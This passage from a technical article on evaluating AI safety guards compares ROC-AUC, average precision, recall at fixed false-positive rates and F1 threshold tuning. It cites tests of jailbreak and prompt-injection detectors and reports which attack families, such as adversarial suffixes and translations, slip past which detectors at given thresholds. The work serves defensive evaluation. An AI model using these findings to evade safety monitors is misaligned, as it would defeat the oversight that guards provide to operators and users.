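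Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, found nearly this pattern in real detectors. They tested four detectors that look for jailbreaks in a chat model's internal signals, such as its activations or gradients. Each detector ran on four chat models and faced twelve families of published attacks. The thresholds came from real users' harmless prompts and aimed at a false-positive rate of 5% or 1%. (Thresholds set on curated prompts did worse on real traffic, as a later section describes.)

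Here are some results at the 5% budget for MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's internal representations with those of 1,600 stored harmless and malicious prompts:

| Chat model | Type of attack | ROC-AUC | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Adversarial suffix | 0.942 | 0.114 |
| Llama 3 | Adversarial suffix | 0.918 | 0.002 |
| Llama 2 | Translation | 0.902 | 0.034 |
| Mistral | Evolved template | 0.925 | 0.108 |
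| Mistral | Adversarial suffix | 0.981 | 1.000 |

If the scores followed two bell curves of equal width, recall would be about 0.73 in the first row and about 0.55 in the second. The real scores are bunched together, so in the first row recall rises from 0.114 to 1.000 as the false-positive rate goes from 5.4% to 7.6%. On the 500 harmless test prompts, that increase is from 27 false alarms to 38.

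The bunching probably comes from the template that the suffix attacks share. Tehabsim and colleagues also built 850 suffix attacks with different harmful requests. MTK on Llama 2 caught 94% of the requests without the suffix and 11% with it, while ROC-AUC fell only from 0.979 to 0.940. Harmful texts from ordinary users are probably more varied than attacks built from one template, so jumps this sharp may be less common for a head that covers hate, for example.

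The problem extends beyond MTK and suffixes. Of the 16 combinations of detector and chat model, 11 had at least one sizeable attack family with a ROC-AUC of at least 0.85 and a recall below 0.20 at the 5% budget. Nine still did when the suffix family was excluded.

At the 1% budget, a linear probe (a simple classifier on the model's activations) on Llama 3 had the best mean recall across the twelve families, 0.416. Its mean ROC-AUC was 0.938. On the same model, MTK had a higher ROC-AUC, 0.962, but a recall of only 0.174. At the 5% budget, MTK's recall was 0.742 and the probe's was 0.683, so the detector with the higher ROC-AUC had better recall at 5% but worse recall at 1%.

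The study also includes perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, as a baseline. On Llama 2, perplexity had a mean ROC-AUC of 0.574, barely above chance. Yet at the 1% budget it caught 17% of attacks on average, compared with 12.5% for MTK, which had a ROC-AUC of 0.935. Perplexity caught every suffix attack on that model because the suffixes look like gibberish, but it missed most fluent attacks.

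### A misplaced threshold or poor ranking

If a head has good recall at the highest false-positive rate the operator can accept but low F1 at its current threshold, the threshold is misplaced and moving it solves the problem. This is partly true of the balanced head in the running example. Raising its threshold from 0.5 to 0.95, which is equivalent to 0.16 on the calibrated head, lowers recall to about 0.32 but raises F1 on traffic with 1% harm from 0.10 to about 0.32, without retraining.

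If recall is poor at every acceptable false-positive rate, the problem is the ranking, and moving the threshold only exchanges misses for false alarms. In Tehabsim and colleagues' tests on Llama 3, the linear probe had a ROC-AUC of 0.586 on the suffix attacks, so it could hardly distinguish them from harmless prompts. Another detector, HiddenDetect, had a ROC-AUC of 0.090 and ranked most of the attacks below most of the harmless prompts.

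A poorly chosen threshold and a poor ranking can look the same at the default threshold. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen small classifiers that detect prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in the data an AI agent reads. One test used tool outputs from τ-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark. At a threshold of 0.5, a detector called Sheltron wrongly flagged 4.4% of harmless outputs and Meta's Prompt Guard 1 flagged 4.8%. When Liu raised the thresholds to bring both rates down to 1%, Sheltron caught 95.2% of the injections and Prompt Guard 1 caught 2.9%, so Sheltron needed a new threshold but Prompt Guard 1 needed a better ranking.

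Liu set each threshold and measured its false-positive rate on the same harmless outputs. This slightly favours the detectors, but the effect is far too small to explain the difference between 95% and 3%.

### Harmless texts at the top of the scale

Many guards fall between these cases. They rank texts well overall, so ROC-AUC is high, but a small group of harmless texts scores as high as the harmful ones or higher. If that group's share of all harmless texts exceeds the highest false-positive rate the operator accepts, every threshold that meets the limit is higher than the scores of many harmful texts.

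PIGuard, another detector in Liu's test, scored a tool's message that a password had been updated at 1.00. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 2.1% of the injections in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks, but 95.1% of those in BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code that it was partly trained on. How well a detector ranks texts therefore depends on the texts as well as the detector.

Some models are also extremely confident when they are wrong. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B as a guard that can write out its reasoning before the verdict. With reasoning, its average recall was 76.9% at a threshold of 0.5, where the false-positive rate was 15.3%, but 13.8% at a false-positive rate of 1%. Without reasoning, the guard was less accurate overall, but its recall at a 1% false-positive rate was 40.0%.

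Reasoning pushed most scores close to 0 or 1, including those of wrongly flagged texts. The model assigned one harmless prompt a 9% probability of being unsafe before reasoning and 99% after. These scores come from the probabilities of the words "safe" and "unsafe", but a sigmoid head with very large logits can fail in the same way.

How much recall does a given ROC-AUC guarantee? Suppose the false-positive rate is $F$ and recall is $R$. Each missed harmful text scores below at least a share $F$ of the harmless texts. The missed texts alone therefore reduce ROC-AUC by at least $(1-R)F$, which gives

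$$R \ge 1 - \frac{1-\text{ROC-AUC}}{F}$$

At a false-positive rate of 1%, a ROC-AUC of 0.99 or less doesn't guarantee that the head catches any harmful texts. Guaranteeing that it catches half of them requires a ROC-AUC of at least 0.995.

Two sources show how real guards compare with this minimum. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) tested four published safety classifiers. He reports a ROC-AUC of 0.94 for the nine-billion-parameter ShieldGemma, and a recall of 0.30 at a 1% false-positive rate. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* model card compares two generations of its jailbreak detector on a private English benchmark. The table also shows what recall would be if the scores for each class followed bell curves of equal width.

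| Guard | ROC-AUC | Measured recall at 1% | With bell curves | Guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.987 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0 |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | 0.995 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 0.998 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

Even well-behaved scores with ShieldGemma's ROC-AUC of 0.94 would miss more than half the harmful texts at this false-positive rate, so its low recall is not very surprising. Prompt Guard 1's result is more surprising. Its recall is lower than ShieldGemma's even though its ROC-AUC is much higher, so a few harmless prompts must score above most of the attacks.

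Meta solved this by expanding the training data and adding a loss term that penalises very large logits on harmless prompts, not by moving the threshold. It attributes the jump in recall to the new loss, saying that known kinds of attack now reliably get the highest scores. The model card has no test that changes only the loss, so it is unclear how much the new data contributed.

The improvement also varies with the test. In Liu's tests at 1%, the larger Prompt Guard 2 caught 69.4% of injections on AgentDojo and 57.9% on τ-bench, compared with 9.5% and 2.9% for Prompt Guard 1. On BIPIA it did worse, catching 10.4% compared with 36.0% for Prompt Guard 1. One likely reason is that Meta narrowed Prompt Guard 2's task to explicit attempts to override instructions.

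Adding examples of the missed texts can repair the ranking, but recall for other categories may fall. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's stored malicious prompts with ones that resembled the suffix attacks, then reset the threshold to the 5% budget. On Llama 3, recall for suffix attacks rose from 0.002 to 1.000, while mean recall for the other eleven families fell from 0.785 to 0.727. On Mistral, recall for suffix attacks fell from 0.438 to 0.324, and mean recall for the other families fell from 0.472 to 0.095.

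### Is average precision better for rare harms?

For rare categories, people often recommend replacing ROC-AUC with average precision, the usual estimate of the area under the precision-recall curve. Average precision is the mean of the precision values measured with the threshold set at each harmful text's score in turn. In the running example, it falls from 0.92 at a prevalence of 50% to 0.67 at 10%, 0.27 at 1% and 0.06 at 0.1%.

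In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argue that ROC plots can mislead on imbalanced data because readers misjudge what a high specificity means. The 1% false-positive rate in the table of OpenAI's categories, for example, sounds excellent when stated as a specificity of 99%. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for evaluating image analysis, gives an example with a ROC-AUC of 0.95 and an average precision of 0.32. It treats average precision as the better guide for a rare class if the test data have the same prevalence as the population of interest.

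Richardson and colleagues reply that ROC-AUC hides nothing here, because precision can be calculated from recall, the false-positive rate and the prevalence, and the ROC curve plots the first two. Average precision describes a classifier's performance on one dataset. It depends on prevalence, and they found no simple way to remove that effect, so comparisons across datasets are unreliable.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, identify what actually separates the two measures. Let $t$ be the score of a random harmful text, $F(t)$ the false-positive rate with the threshold at $t$, and $Q(t)$ the share of all texts that score above $t$. Then

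$$\text{ROC-AUC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[F(t)\big], \qquad \text{average precision} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{F(t)}{Q(t)}\right]$$

$Q(t)$ is small when the threshold $t$ is high, so dividing by it gives more weight to high-scoring false positives. If a harmful text scores just below a harmless one, swapping them raises ROC-AUC by the same amount wherever they are on the scale, but raises average precision more when their scores are high. The choice between the two metrics therefore depends on which errors matter, not on class imbalance itself. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found the claim that average precision is better under class imbalance in 424 of them, 167 of which cited no source for it.

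Their advice to use ROC-AUC when misses are much worse than false alarms doesn't apply well to guards. Their reason is that the threshold will then be low, but in the running example at 1% prevalence, with a miss 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold still flags only 3.4% of harmless texts. ROC-AUC gives most of its weight to false-positive rates far above that.

Their more relevant warning is that choosing models by average precision can favor groups with higher prevalence. When they simulated this with two groups at prevalences of 5% and 1%, the more common group gained more, and in one version ROC-AUC for the rare group fell. A guard developer who pools languages or harm categories into a single average precision could favor the common ones in the same way. Calculating average precision separately for each group avoids this.

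The debate over ROC-AUC and average precision matters less on typical guard benchmarks, where about half the texts are harmful. At that prevalence, both measures are 0.92 for the running example, so average precision doesn't reveal the problem that appears when harms are rare. An evaluator can give each harmless text more weight to imitate real traffic, but the result then depends heavily on the few harmless texts with the highest scores.

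### Partial ROC-AUC and recall at a fixed false-positive rate

Partial ROC-AUC measures the area under only the part of the ROC curve that an operator might use. Richardson and colleagues recommend it when only the top of the ranking matters, and they calculate it up to a false-positive rate of 10%. It doesn't change with prevalence, and in their simulations it distinguished two classifiers that had the same full ROC-AUC but differed among the highest scores.

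Partial ROC-AUC is harder to interpret. In the running example, average recall over false-positive rates from 0 to 10% is 0.59. The machine-learning library scikit-learn rescales partial ROC-AUC so that random scores give 0.5, and it reports the same result as 0.79. Recall at a false-positive rate of 1% is only 0.37, so a 10% limit is too loose for an operator who can accept a rate of at most 1%.

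*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends ROC-AUC for measuring how well a model separates the classes. It advises against average precision and partial ROC-AUC because they violate decision-analytic principles. To assess usefulness in practice, it recommends measures that weigh misses against false alarms at relevant thresholds. The total cost calculated in the previous section does this for guards, but an operator must first specify how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

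To use recall at a fixed false-positive rate, an operator only has to decide what share of harmless texts the guard may flag, and the result needs no conversion. Llorente-Saguer recommends reporting it next to ROC-AUC, as do Tehabsim and colleagues. Llorente-Saguer tested three ways of fitting a detector to a language model's activations. Across twelve models, their mean ROC-AUCs were close, at 0.982, 0.975 and 0.962, but their recalls at a 1% false-positive rate were 0.80, 0.71 and 0.61.

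Recall at a fixed false-positive rate has weaknesses too. It covers a single point on the ROC curve, and the ranking of detectors can change between 1% and 5%, as it did for MTK and the linear probe. With 500 harmless test prompts, a 1% rate means five false alarms, and the true rate could plausibly be from 0.3% to 2.3%. Easy harmless texts also inflate this measure, as they do ROC-AUC. In the running example, adding nine trivial harmless texts for each existing one raises recall at 1% from 0.37 to 0.76.

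A low false-positive rate can still produce an unmanageable number of false alarms. At a million texts a day, a 1% false-positive rate means about 10,000 false alarms a day, whatever the head's recall. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a paper on software for detecting early oesophageal cancer, makes the same point about rare disease and adds that neither ROC-AUC nor average precision shows the workload from false alarms.

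## Choosing the threshold that maximises F1

A common way to choose a head's threshold is to try every possible one on labelled data and keep the one with the highest F1. If the scores are calibrated, that threshold is half the highest F1, so it never exceeds 0.5. The method works well for common harms, but for rare ones it can pick a threshold that flags thousands of harmless texts to catch a few harmful ones.

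### The threshold sweep

F1 depends on three counts: correct flags (TP), false alarms (FP) and misses (FN). The harmonic mean of precision and recall simplifies to

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

The denominator equals the number of flagged texts plus the number of harmful texts. The search, or sweep, runs on validation texts, which have labels but played no part in training:

1. Sort the texts from the highest score to the lowest.
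2. Start with nothing flagged, so every harmful text counts as a miss.
3. Move down the list and flag one text at a time. A harmful text turns a miss into a correct flag, and a harmless text adds a false alarm. Texts with equal scores must move together.
4. Calculate F1 after each step.
5. Put the threshold halfway between the last text flagged when F1 was highest and the next text down.

Fan and Lin (2007), in *A Study on Threshold Selection for Multi-label Classification*, give an example with ten items, of which the 1st, 2nd, 4th and 6th are positive:

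| Items flagged | Correct flags | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.73 |

The best threshold lies between the scores of the sixth and seventh items. F1 falls and recovers twice before that point, so the sweep has to go through the whole list.

*Optimizing F-Measures* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2012) proves that, on large samples, no rule achieves a higher F1 than a threshold on the true probability. Scores that rank the texts in the same order as the true probabilities do just as well, so the sweep doesn't need calibrated scores.

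### Half the best F1

*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves where the best threshold must be when scores are calibrated. The argument is short if the set of texts is large enough for counts to stay close to their averages.

Suppose a head flags some texts and has an F1 of $F = 2\,TP/D$, where $D$ is the number of flagged texts plus the number of harmful texts. Now flag one more text, which is harmful with probability $p$. On average, the numerator rises by $2p$. The denominator rises by exactly 1, because there is one more flagged text and the number of harmful texts hasn't changed. F1 goes up if

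$$\frac{2\,TP + 2p}{D + 1} > \frac{2\,TP}{D}, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad p > \frac{F}{2}$$

So flagging a text helps only if its probability of harm is more than half the current F1. At the best threshold, moving the cut in either direction must not help. The texts just above it therefore have probabilities of at least half the best F1, and the texts just below have at most that. With $F^*$ for the best F1, the threshold is

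$$t^* = \frac{F^*}{2}$$

F1 can't exceed 1, so $t^*$ can't exceed 0.5. Flagging everything gives an F1 of $2\pi/(1+\pi)$ at prevalence $\pi$, so $t^*$ is at least $\pi/(1+\pi)$, which is 1/3 on balanced data.

The calibrated head from the running example behaves as the theorem predicts:

| Prevalence | Best F1 | Best threshold | Recall there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.844 | 0.422 | 0.88 |
| 10% | 0.612 | 0.306 | 0.62 |
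| 1% | 0.321 | 0.161 | 0.32 |
| 0.1% | 0.129 | 0.065 | 0.13 |

In a set of 100,000 texts, 1,000 of them harmful (1% prevalence), the classifier head with a threshold of 0.161 catches 319 of the harmful texts and raises 668 false alarms. Its F1 is 0.32, nearly twice the 0.17 it gets with a threshold of 0.5.

Maximising F1 makes the right decision about a text depend on the other texts in the set. A text with a 20% chance of being harmful is worth flagging in the 1% row but not in the 10% row. Lipton and colleagues give a more extreme example. A text with a probability of 0.1 should be flagged if it has the highest probability in its batch. But if all the others in a large batch have a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is about 2/3, the threshold is 1/3, and the same text should not be flagged.

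The theorem also implies that a head that has learned nothing maximises F1 by flagging everything. When calibrated, such a head gives every text a score equal to the prevalence $\pi$. This score is always above $\pi/(1+\pi)$, which is half the F1 from flagging everything. At 1% prevalence, flagging a random tenth of the texts gives an F1 of 0.018, and flagging all of them gives 0.020. Maximising F1 would therefore produce ten times as many false alarms for a gain of 0.002.

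### Micro and macro F1 treat rare heads differently

For a guard with $K$ heads, macro F1 (the mean over the heads) and micro F1 (one value from the pooled counts) are

$$F_{\text{macro}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\frac{2\,TP_c}{2\,TP_c+FP_c+FN_c}, \qquad F_{\text{micro}} = \frac{2\sum_c TP_c}{\sum_c \left(2\,TP_c+FP_c+FN_c\right)}$$

Each threshold affects only one term of the macro average, so a developer can maximise macro F1 by sweeping each head separately. If the heads are calibrated, the optimal threshold for each is half that head's best F1. Micro F1 pools the decisions from every pairing of a text with a head, as *Optimizing Pseudo-Linear Performance Measures* (Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet, 2015) describes. The proof above also applies to this pool, so calibrated heads all share one optimal threshold, which is half the best micro F1.

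Suppose a guard has two heads like the one in the running example, for harms with prevalences of 10% and 1%. The best thresholds are:

| | Maximising macro F1 | Maximising micro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the common harm | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Threshold for the rare harm | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Recall for the common harm | 62% | 63% |
| Recall for the rare harm | 32% | 19% |
| False alarms for the rare harm, per 100,000 texts | 668 | 208 |

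The common harm supplies most of the counts in the micro average, so its threshold hardly moves and the rare head's threshold has to be nearly equal to it. If the rare head were useless, maximising macro F1 would make it flag every text, while maximising micro F1 would make it flag none. Under the any-category rule, one head that flags every text makes the whole guard do the same.

Fan and Lin found the same tendency in real data. On a set of yeast genes with 14 possible labels, tuning thresholds for macro F1 produced 3,026 correct labels and 2,446 false ones, compared with 2,783 correct and 1,485 false when tuning for micro F1.

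Macro F1 weights all heads equally, but rare heads have more influence on it. Lipton and colleagues consider two useless heads that flag everything, one for a label with 50% prevalence and one for a label with 10%. Their F1 values are 0.67 and 0.18, for a mean of 0.42. Perfecting the rare head would raise the mean to 0.83, compared with 0.59 for perfecting the common one.

Both averages also depend on which texts they include. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026), a guard benchmark with 15 harm categories, calculates micro and macro F1 only on unsafe texts, to separate recognising the category from recognising harm. This is a sensible way to test categorisation, but false alarms on safe texts don't lower the score, so thresholds tuned on it would be too low for ordinary traffic.

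### Platypus in a third of the documents

Lipton and colleagues encountered the useless-head problem when they assigned biomedical articles subject terms from a vocabulary of 26,853. They used linear regression on the words of each title and abstract, after compressing the word data in a way that can erase the signal from very rare words. They then set thresholds to maximise either micro or macro F1.

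The predictions looked normal with thresholds chosen to maximise micro-F1. With thresholds chosen to maximise macro-F1, the model assigned several very rare terms, including "Platypus" and "Phosphinic Acids", to more than a third of the test documents. It predicted "Platypus" 980 times, nearly as often as "Middle Aged", which it predicted 1,028 times. The best F1 for "Platypus" was 0.00047, so its threshold was half that, 0.00023. For "Humans", the best F1 was 0.916 and the threshold was 0.458.

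Averaging over thousands of terms hid the failure. It would be easier to spot in a guard with a dozen heads, if the developer looks at each head's false alarms as well as the average.

### A sweep with 20 harmful texts

Even a good head can get a bad threshold if the validation set has few harmful texts. The table compares two thresholds that the sweep would try for the running example's calibrated head on 2,000 validation texts, 20 of them harmful. The last three columns show typical validation results, rounded to whole texts.

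| Threshold | True F1 | False alarms per 100,000 texts | Caught, of 20 | False alarms | Measured F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 1,380 | 8 | 28 | 0.29 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 297 | 5 | 6 | 0.32 |

With these counts, F1 is highest at a threshold of 0.25. If two more harmful texts had scored just above 0.10, F1 at 0.10 would have been 0.34, and that threshold would have been chosen instead. The number of harmful texts caught at 0.10 has a standard deviation of 2.2, so chance could easily change which threshold is chosen. The false-alarm rates at the two thresholds differ almost fivefold.

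The full sweep compares about 2,000 thresholds, so chance is more likely to affect which one wins. The winning F1 also tends to be too high, which Lipton and colleagues call a winner's curse, so it needs checking on separate test data. With a useless head, chance can even make the sweep choose a threshold near the top of the scale instead of one that flags everything. This happens if the highest-scoring of the 2,000 texts is harmful, because flagging it alone gives an F1 of 0.095, while flagging everything gives 0.020.

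Tuning on real data can produce much worse thresholds than this calculation suggests. Fan and Lin swept thresholds for 94 labels on medical documents. For one label with 19 positives among 5,000 training documents, the tuned threshold produced 22 correct flags and 1,318 false ones on 5,000 test documents. For another label, with 28 training positives, the tuned threshold produced 20 correct flags and 3,097 false ones.

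In *On the Thresholding Strategy for Infrequent Labels in Multi-label Classification*, Lin and Lin (2023) explain why maximising F1 can select a very low threshold. F1 is zero when a head catches no positives, however few false alarms it raises, so any threshold that catches at least one positive has a higher F1 than every threshold that catches none. In one of their examples, the threshold with the highest F1 caught one of two positives and raised 1,419 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.0014. *Interim Report on Human-Guided Adaptive Hyperparameter Optimization with Multi-Fidelity Sprints* (2025) describes a similar failure early in fine-tuning, when positives were scarce and the sweep set a threshold so low that it filtered out almost nothing.

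### Floors, smoothing and shared thresholds

The oldest remedy is to set a minimum F1. If a label's best validation F1 is below, say, 0.1, the developer ignores the sweep and sets the threshold to the highest validation score. In Fan and Lin's test, this cut false alarms for the label with 19 training positives from 1,318 to 5, but it also cut correct flags from 22 to none. Lin and Lin suggest using the highest score among the negatives instead, so that positives scoring above every negative still get flagged.

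They also propose smoothing F1 by adding constants $a$ and $b$:

$$F_{\text{smooth}} = \frac{a + 2\,TP}{b + 2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

With both constants set to 1, the threshold with 1,419 false alarms scores 0.002, while flagging nothing scores 0.33, so that threshold is not chosen. A third proposal is to maximise the sum of micro and macro F1, because counts from the other labels then smooth the score.

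Lin and Lin tested these methods on text collections with thousands of labels. Most of the labels had fewer than ten training examples.

| Method | EUR-Lex, micro F1 | EUR-Lex, macro F1 | Wiki10-31K, micro F1 | Wiki10-31K, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default threshold | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Plain sweep | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Sweep with a floor | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
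| Smoothing, same constants for all labels | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Smoothing, constants chosen per label | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Sum of micro and macro F1 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.13 |

The plain sweep raised macro F1 but greatly lowered micro F1, because false alarms on rare labels dominated the pooled counts. Choosing the smoothing constants separately for each label reintroduced much of the overfitting. On a news collection with 101 labels, few of them rare, the plain sweep improved both averages, raising macro F1 from 0.50 to 0.62. Most guards resemble the news collection more than the other two collections, but their rarest categories may not.

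Another option is to shrink each head's threshold towards a shared one. A head with $n$ validation positives could use the weighted average

$$z = \frac{n\,z_{\text{head}} + k\,z_{\text{shared}}}{n + k}$$

where each $z$ is the logit of a threshold and $k$ sets the strength of the pull. With $n = k = 20$, a head whose own sweep gave 0.05 and a shared threshold of 0.30 would end up at 0.13. The developer should choose $k$ for all heads together, for the same reason as the smoothing constants. Shrinking makes sense only if a score means the same thing on every head, so heads with different class weights need correcting first.

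If the scores are calibrated, a developer can also estimate F1 without labels. The scores of the flagged texts add up to the expected number of correct flags, so the estimate uses every text, not just the 20 known positives. Ye and colleagues tested a method that chooses how many of the top-ranked texts to flag by maximising expected F1. Across 90 news topics, many of them rare, its macro F1 was 0.399, compared with 0.366 for a tuned threshold. The two methods performed equally on the ten most common topics, but the expected-F1 method did much worse in simulations where the probabilities were badly wrong.

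None of these methods can make up for missing examples. A floor may be acceptable for vulgarity, but for a severe harm it can effectively switch off the head, and finding more validation examples of that harm is better.

### How much tuning gained on guard benchmarks

Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar (2025) compared tuned and untuned thresholds for FanarGuard, a guard that covers Arabic and English. It rates responses from 1 (extremely harmful) to 5 (harmless) instead of using sigmoid scores. For each of its three versions, they chose the threshold with the highest F1 on training data, then used it on five benchmarks. The tuned thresholds were 3.3, 3.1 and 3.0. They report that using the scale's midpoint, 3.0, for every version lowered average F1 by 1.2% to 2.4%.

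That range can't apply to all three versions, because the third already had a tuned threshold of 3.0. In their results, the 2.4% is a fall from 0.83 to 0.81 in English for the first version, and the 1.2% is a fall from 0.82 to 0.81 in Arabic for the second. Fatehkia and colleagues link the small loss to how close the tuned thresholds were to the midpoint. The comparison therefore shows that a default threshold can work well when it happens to be close to the tuned one, but not that 0.5 is good enough for a sigmoid head.

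Their sweep for Google's ShieldGemma, which does output scores between 0 and 1, gave best thresholds of 0.14 for the two-billion-parameter model and 0.17 for the nine-billion-parameter one. This fits the earlier finding that ShieldGemma's F1 on Southeast Asian languages peaked at a threshold near 0.1. The theorem also gives a rough check of calibration. A calibrated head whose best threshold is 0.14 would have a best F1 of 0.28, but the smaller ShieldGemma averaged 0.68 on the English benchmarks. Its scores are therefore probably too low, although combining four harm types into one verdict could explain part of the gap.

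### When F1 is the wrong target

F1 ignores true negatives, the harmless texts that a guard correctly passes. If the confusion matrix near the start had 90,000 harmless texts instead of 900, but still 45 false alarms, the false-positive rate would fall from 5% to 0.05% and F1 would stay at 0.71. An operator therefore can't tell from F1 whether a guard meets a limit on the false-positive rate.

Maximising F1 also fixes the trade-off between misses and false alarms, so the operator doesn't choose it. Puthiya Parambath and colleagues proved that maximising F1 is equivalent to minimising a weighted sum of misses and false alarms, with weight $1 - F^*/2$ on each miss and $F^*/2$ on each false alarm, where $F^*$ is the highest achievable F1. In the running example, this makes a miss 1.4 times as bad as a false alarm at 50% prevalence, 5.2 times at 1% and 14 times at 0.1%. If a better head raised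 the best F1 at 1% prevalence from 0.32 to 0.80, the ratio would fall from 5.2 to 1.5, even though the harm would be just as serious.

For an operator who considers a miss 19 times as bad as a false positive, the F1 threshold of 0.161 has a total cost of about 13,600 per 100,000 texts. That is more than a sixth higher than the cost at 0.05, the threshold from the cost rule.

Operators can give recall more weight by using a variant called $F_\beta$ with $\beta$ above 1. For a calibrated head, the best threshold is then the best $F_\beta$ divided by $1+\beta^2$, so with $\beta = 2$ it is a fifth of the best $F_2$. But the implied penalty for a miss still changes whenever the head or the prevalence does. F1 remains useful for ranking guards in a benchmark that needs a single number, though Lipton and colleagues note that reporting precision and recall separately is more informative.

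## Correlated categories and the rule that any flagged category blocks

Good thresholds for the individual heads don't guarantee a good overall verdict. The any-category rule flags a text only if at least one score reaches its threshold, so several moderate scores can't combine to trigger a flag. False alarms accumulate across heads, because a false positive from one head is enough to flag a harmless text. Both effects depend on how often the harms occur together and how often the heads make errors on the same texts.

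### Independent heads, dependent harms

The guard scores and thresholds its heads separately, but the harms they detect often occur together.

In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured correlations between 14 harm categories on question-and-answer pairs that crowdworkers had labelled. The labels for discrimination and hate speech had a correlation of 0.408. At this correlation, if each category applied to 10% of texts, 47% of the texts in one would also belong to the other, compared with 10% if the two were unrelated.

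Animal abuse and misinformation showed no correlation, and Ji and colleagues suggest this may be because both are uncommon in their data. Correlations near zero are hard to interpret for rare categories. Two categories that each apply to 1% of texts and never overlap have a correlation of about −0.01, which looks much the same as no relationship.

Measured overlap also depends on how the data is labelled. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) used three language models to label each response and kept every category that any of them assigned. If one model labels a response as a threat and another labels it as violence, the response gets both labels, even though neither model assigned both. Some of the overlap in such a dataset may therefore come from disagreement between the models.

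In *On label dependence and loss minimization in multi-label classification* (2012), Dembczyński, Waegeman and colleagues distinguish two kinds of dependence. Marginal dependence is a pattern across texts, such as hateful texts being discriminatory more often than other texts. Conditional dependence exists if, after the guard has read a particular text, learning the right answer for one category would still change the odds for another.

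Correlation across texts and dependence within a single text can each occur without the other. Suppose hate and violence always occur together in a dataset, but every text makes it obvious whether they apply. The labels are perfectly correlated across texts, but once the text is known, neither label adds information about the other. Now suppose a message may be a joke between friends. If it is serious, it is both a threat and hate speech, and if it is a joke, it is neither. The labels then depend on each other even after the guard has processed the text. A verdict on one text requires knowing this conditional dependence, which the correlation of 0.408 does not measure.

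### A harmless answer that made a question look harmful

A shared encoder can also produce errors that separate heads would not make. A reply in the forum thread about DeshwalX's guard gives an extreme example. Two of the guard's four heads are supposed to judge only the prompt. The tester kept the prompt the same and changed what came after it:

| Input | Prompt-harm score |
|---|---|
| "What time does the library close?" | 0.005 |
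| The same question and a harmless answer | 0.994 |
| The same question and a short refusal | 0.999 |
| The same question and a policy-style refusal | 0.998 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the guard would pass the question alone but block it once a chatbot had answered.

The standard classifier built on this encoder summarises the prompt and response together in one vector and passes it to all four heads, so the response can affect the prompt heads' scores. This shared vector may have caused the error, but there are other possible explanations. The training texts with responses may come from sources with more harmful prompts, or the classifier may have learned to associate the words that introduce a response with harmful prompts. It may have learned the same association for refusals, which usually follow harmful prompts. Adding the introductory words to prompts without a response would help to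 separate these explanations.

The refusal head has a related problem. It scored the same refusal 0.999 after a harmful prompt and 0.054 after a harmless one. The head needs the prompt as input because a refusal only makes sense in relation to a request, but it should also detect refusals of harmless requests.

The tester suggests scoring the prompt in a separate pass, without the response. This requires no retraining, but the guard has to run twice. The test set was small and handwritten, so it can't show how often the error occurs.

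### Five scores of 0.3

Let $p_c$ be the probability that category $c$ applies to a text. The probability that at least one category applies has a lower and an upper bound:

$$\max_c p_c \;\le\; P(\text{any harm}) \;\le\; \min\Big(1, \sum_c p_c\Big)$$

The probability that at least one category of harm is present is no lower than the highest probability for any single category. It is no higher than the sum of the category probabilities, because the sum counts overlap between categories more than once. If the categories are conditionally independent, the probability is $1 - \prod_c (1-p_c)$, where $p_c$ is the probability of category $c$.

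Suppose five calibrated heads all give a text a score of 0.3. No score reaches 0.5, so the guard passes the text. The probability that the text is harmful could be any of these:

| How the categories relate on this text | Probability of some harm |
|---|---|
| All five apply or none does | 0.30 |
| Independent | 0.83 |
| As little overlap as possible | 1.00 |

The same five scores can be correct both for a text that is probably harmless and for one that is certainly harmful, so calibrating the heads better won't help.

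Lower thresholds have the same problem. The cost rule gives a threshold of 0.05 when a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. At that threshold, the guard passes a text that scores 0.04 on all five heads. If the categories are independent, the chance that the text is harmful in at least one category is 0.18, well above the threshold.

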